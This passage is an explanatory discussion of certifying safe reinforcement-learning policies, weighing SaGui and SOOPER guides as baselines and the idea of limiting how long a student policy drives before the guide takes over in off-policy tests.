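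A certified SaGui guide could serve as Dejavu's first baseline, and its randomness would help because it tries many different actions. But it ignores the goal. If the guide turns towards the goal with probability 0.125 and the candidate does so with probability 0.5, the ratio is 4, which exceeds the cap in a single step. The engineers would have to work through a series of candidates, each slightly more likely than the last to move towards the goal, with hundreds of episodes for each. SOOPER's guide is a more practical starting point because it has already learned the task.

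A certificate for the guide driving alone also doesn't cover cases where the guide takes over from a student. Engineers could instead treat the student and guide as one candidate and limit how long the student may drive. While the guide is in control, baseline and candidate act identically, so every ratio is 1 and the weight stops changing. A candidate that lets the student drive only the first five steps of each episode would be much easier to test than one that lets it drive the whole episode, and engineers could add a few more steps after each approval. Tangri and Calliess did not try this, and their method would still require the student to stay unchanged during each test.
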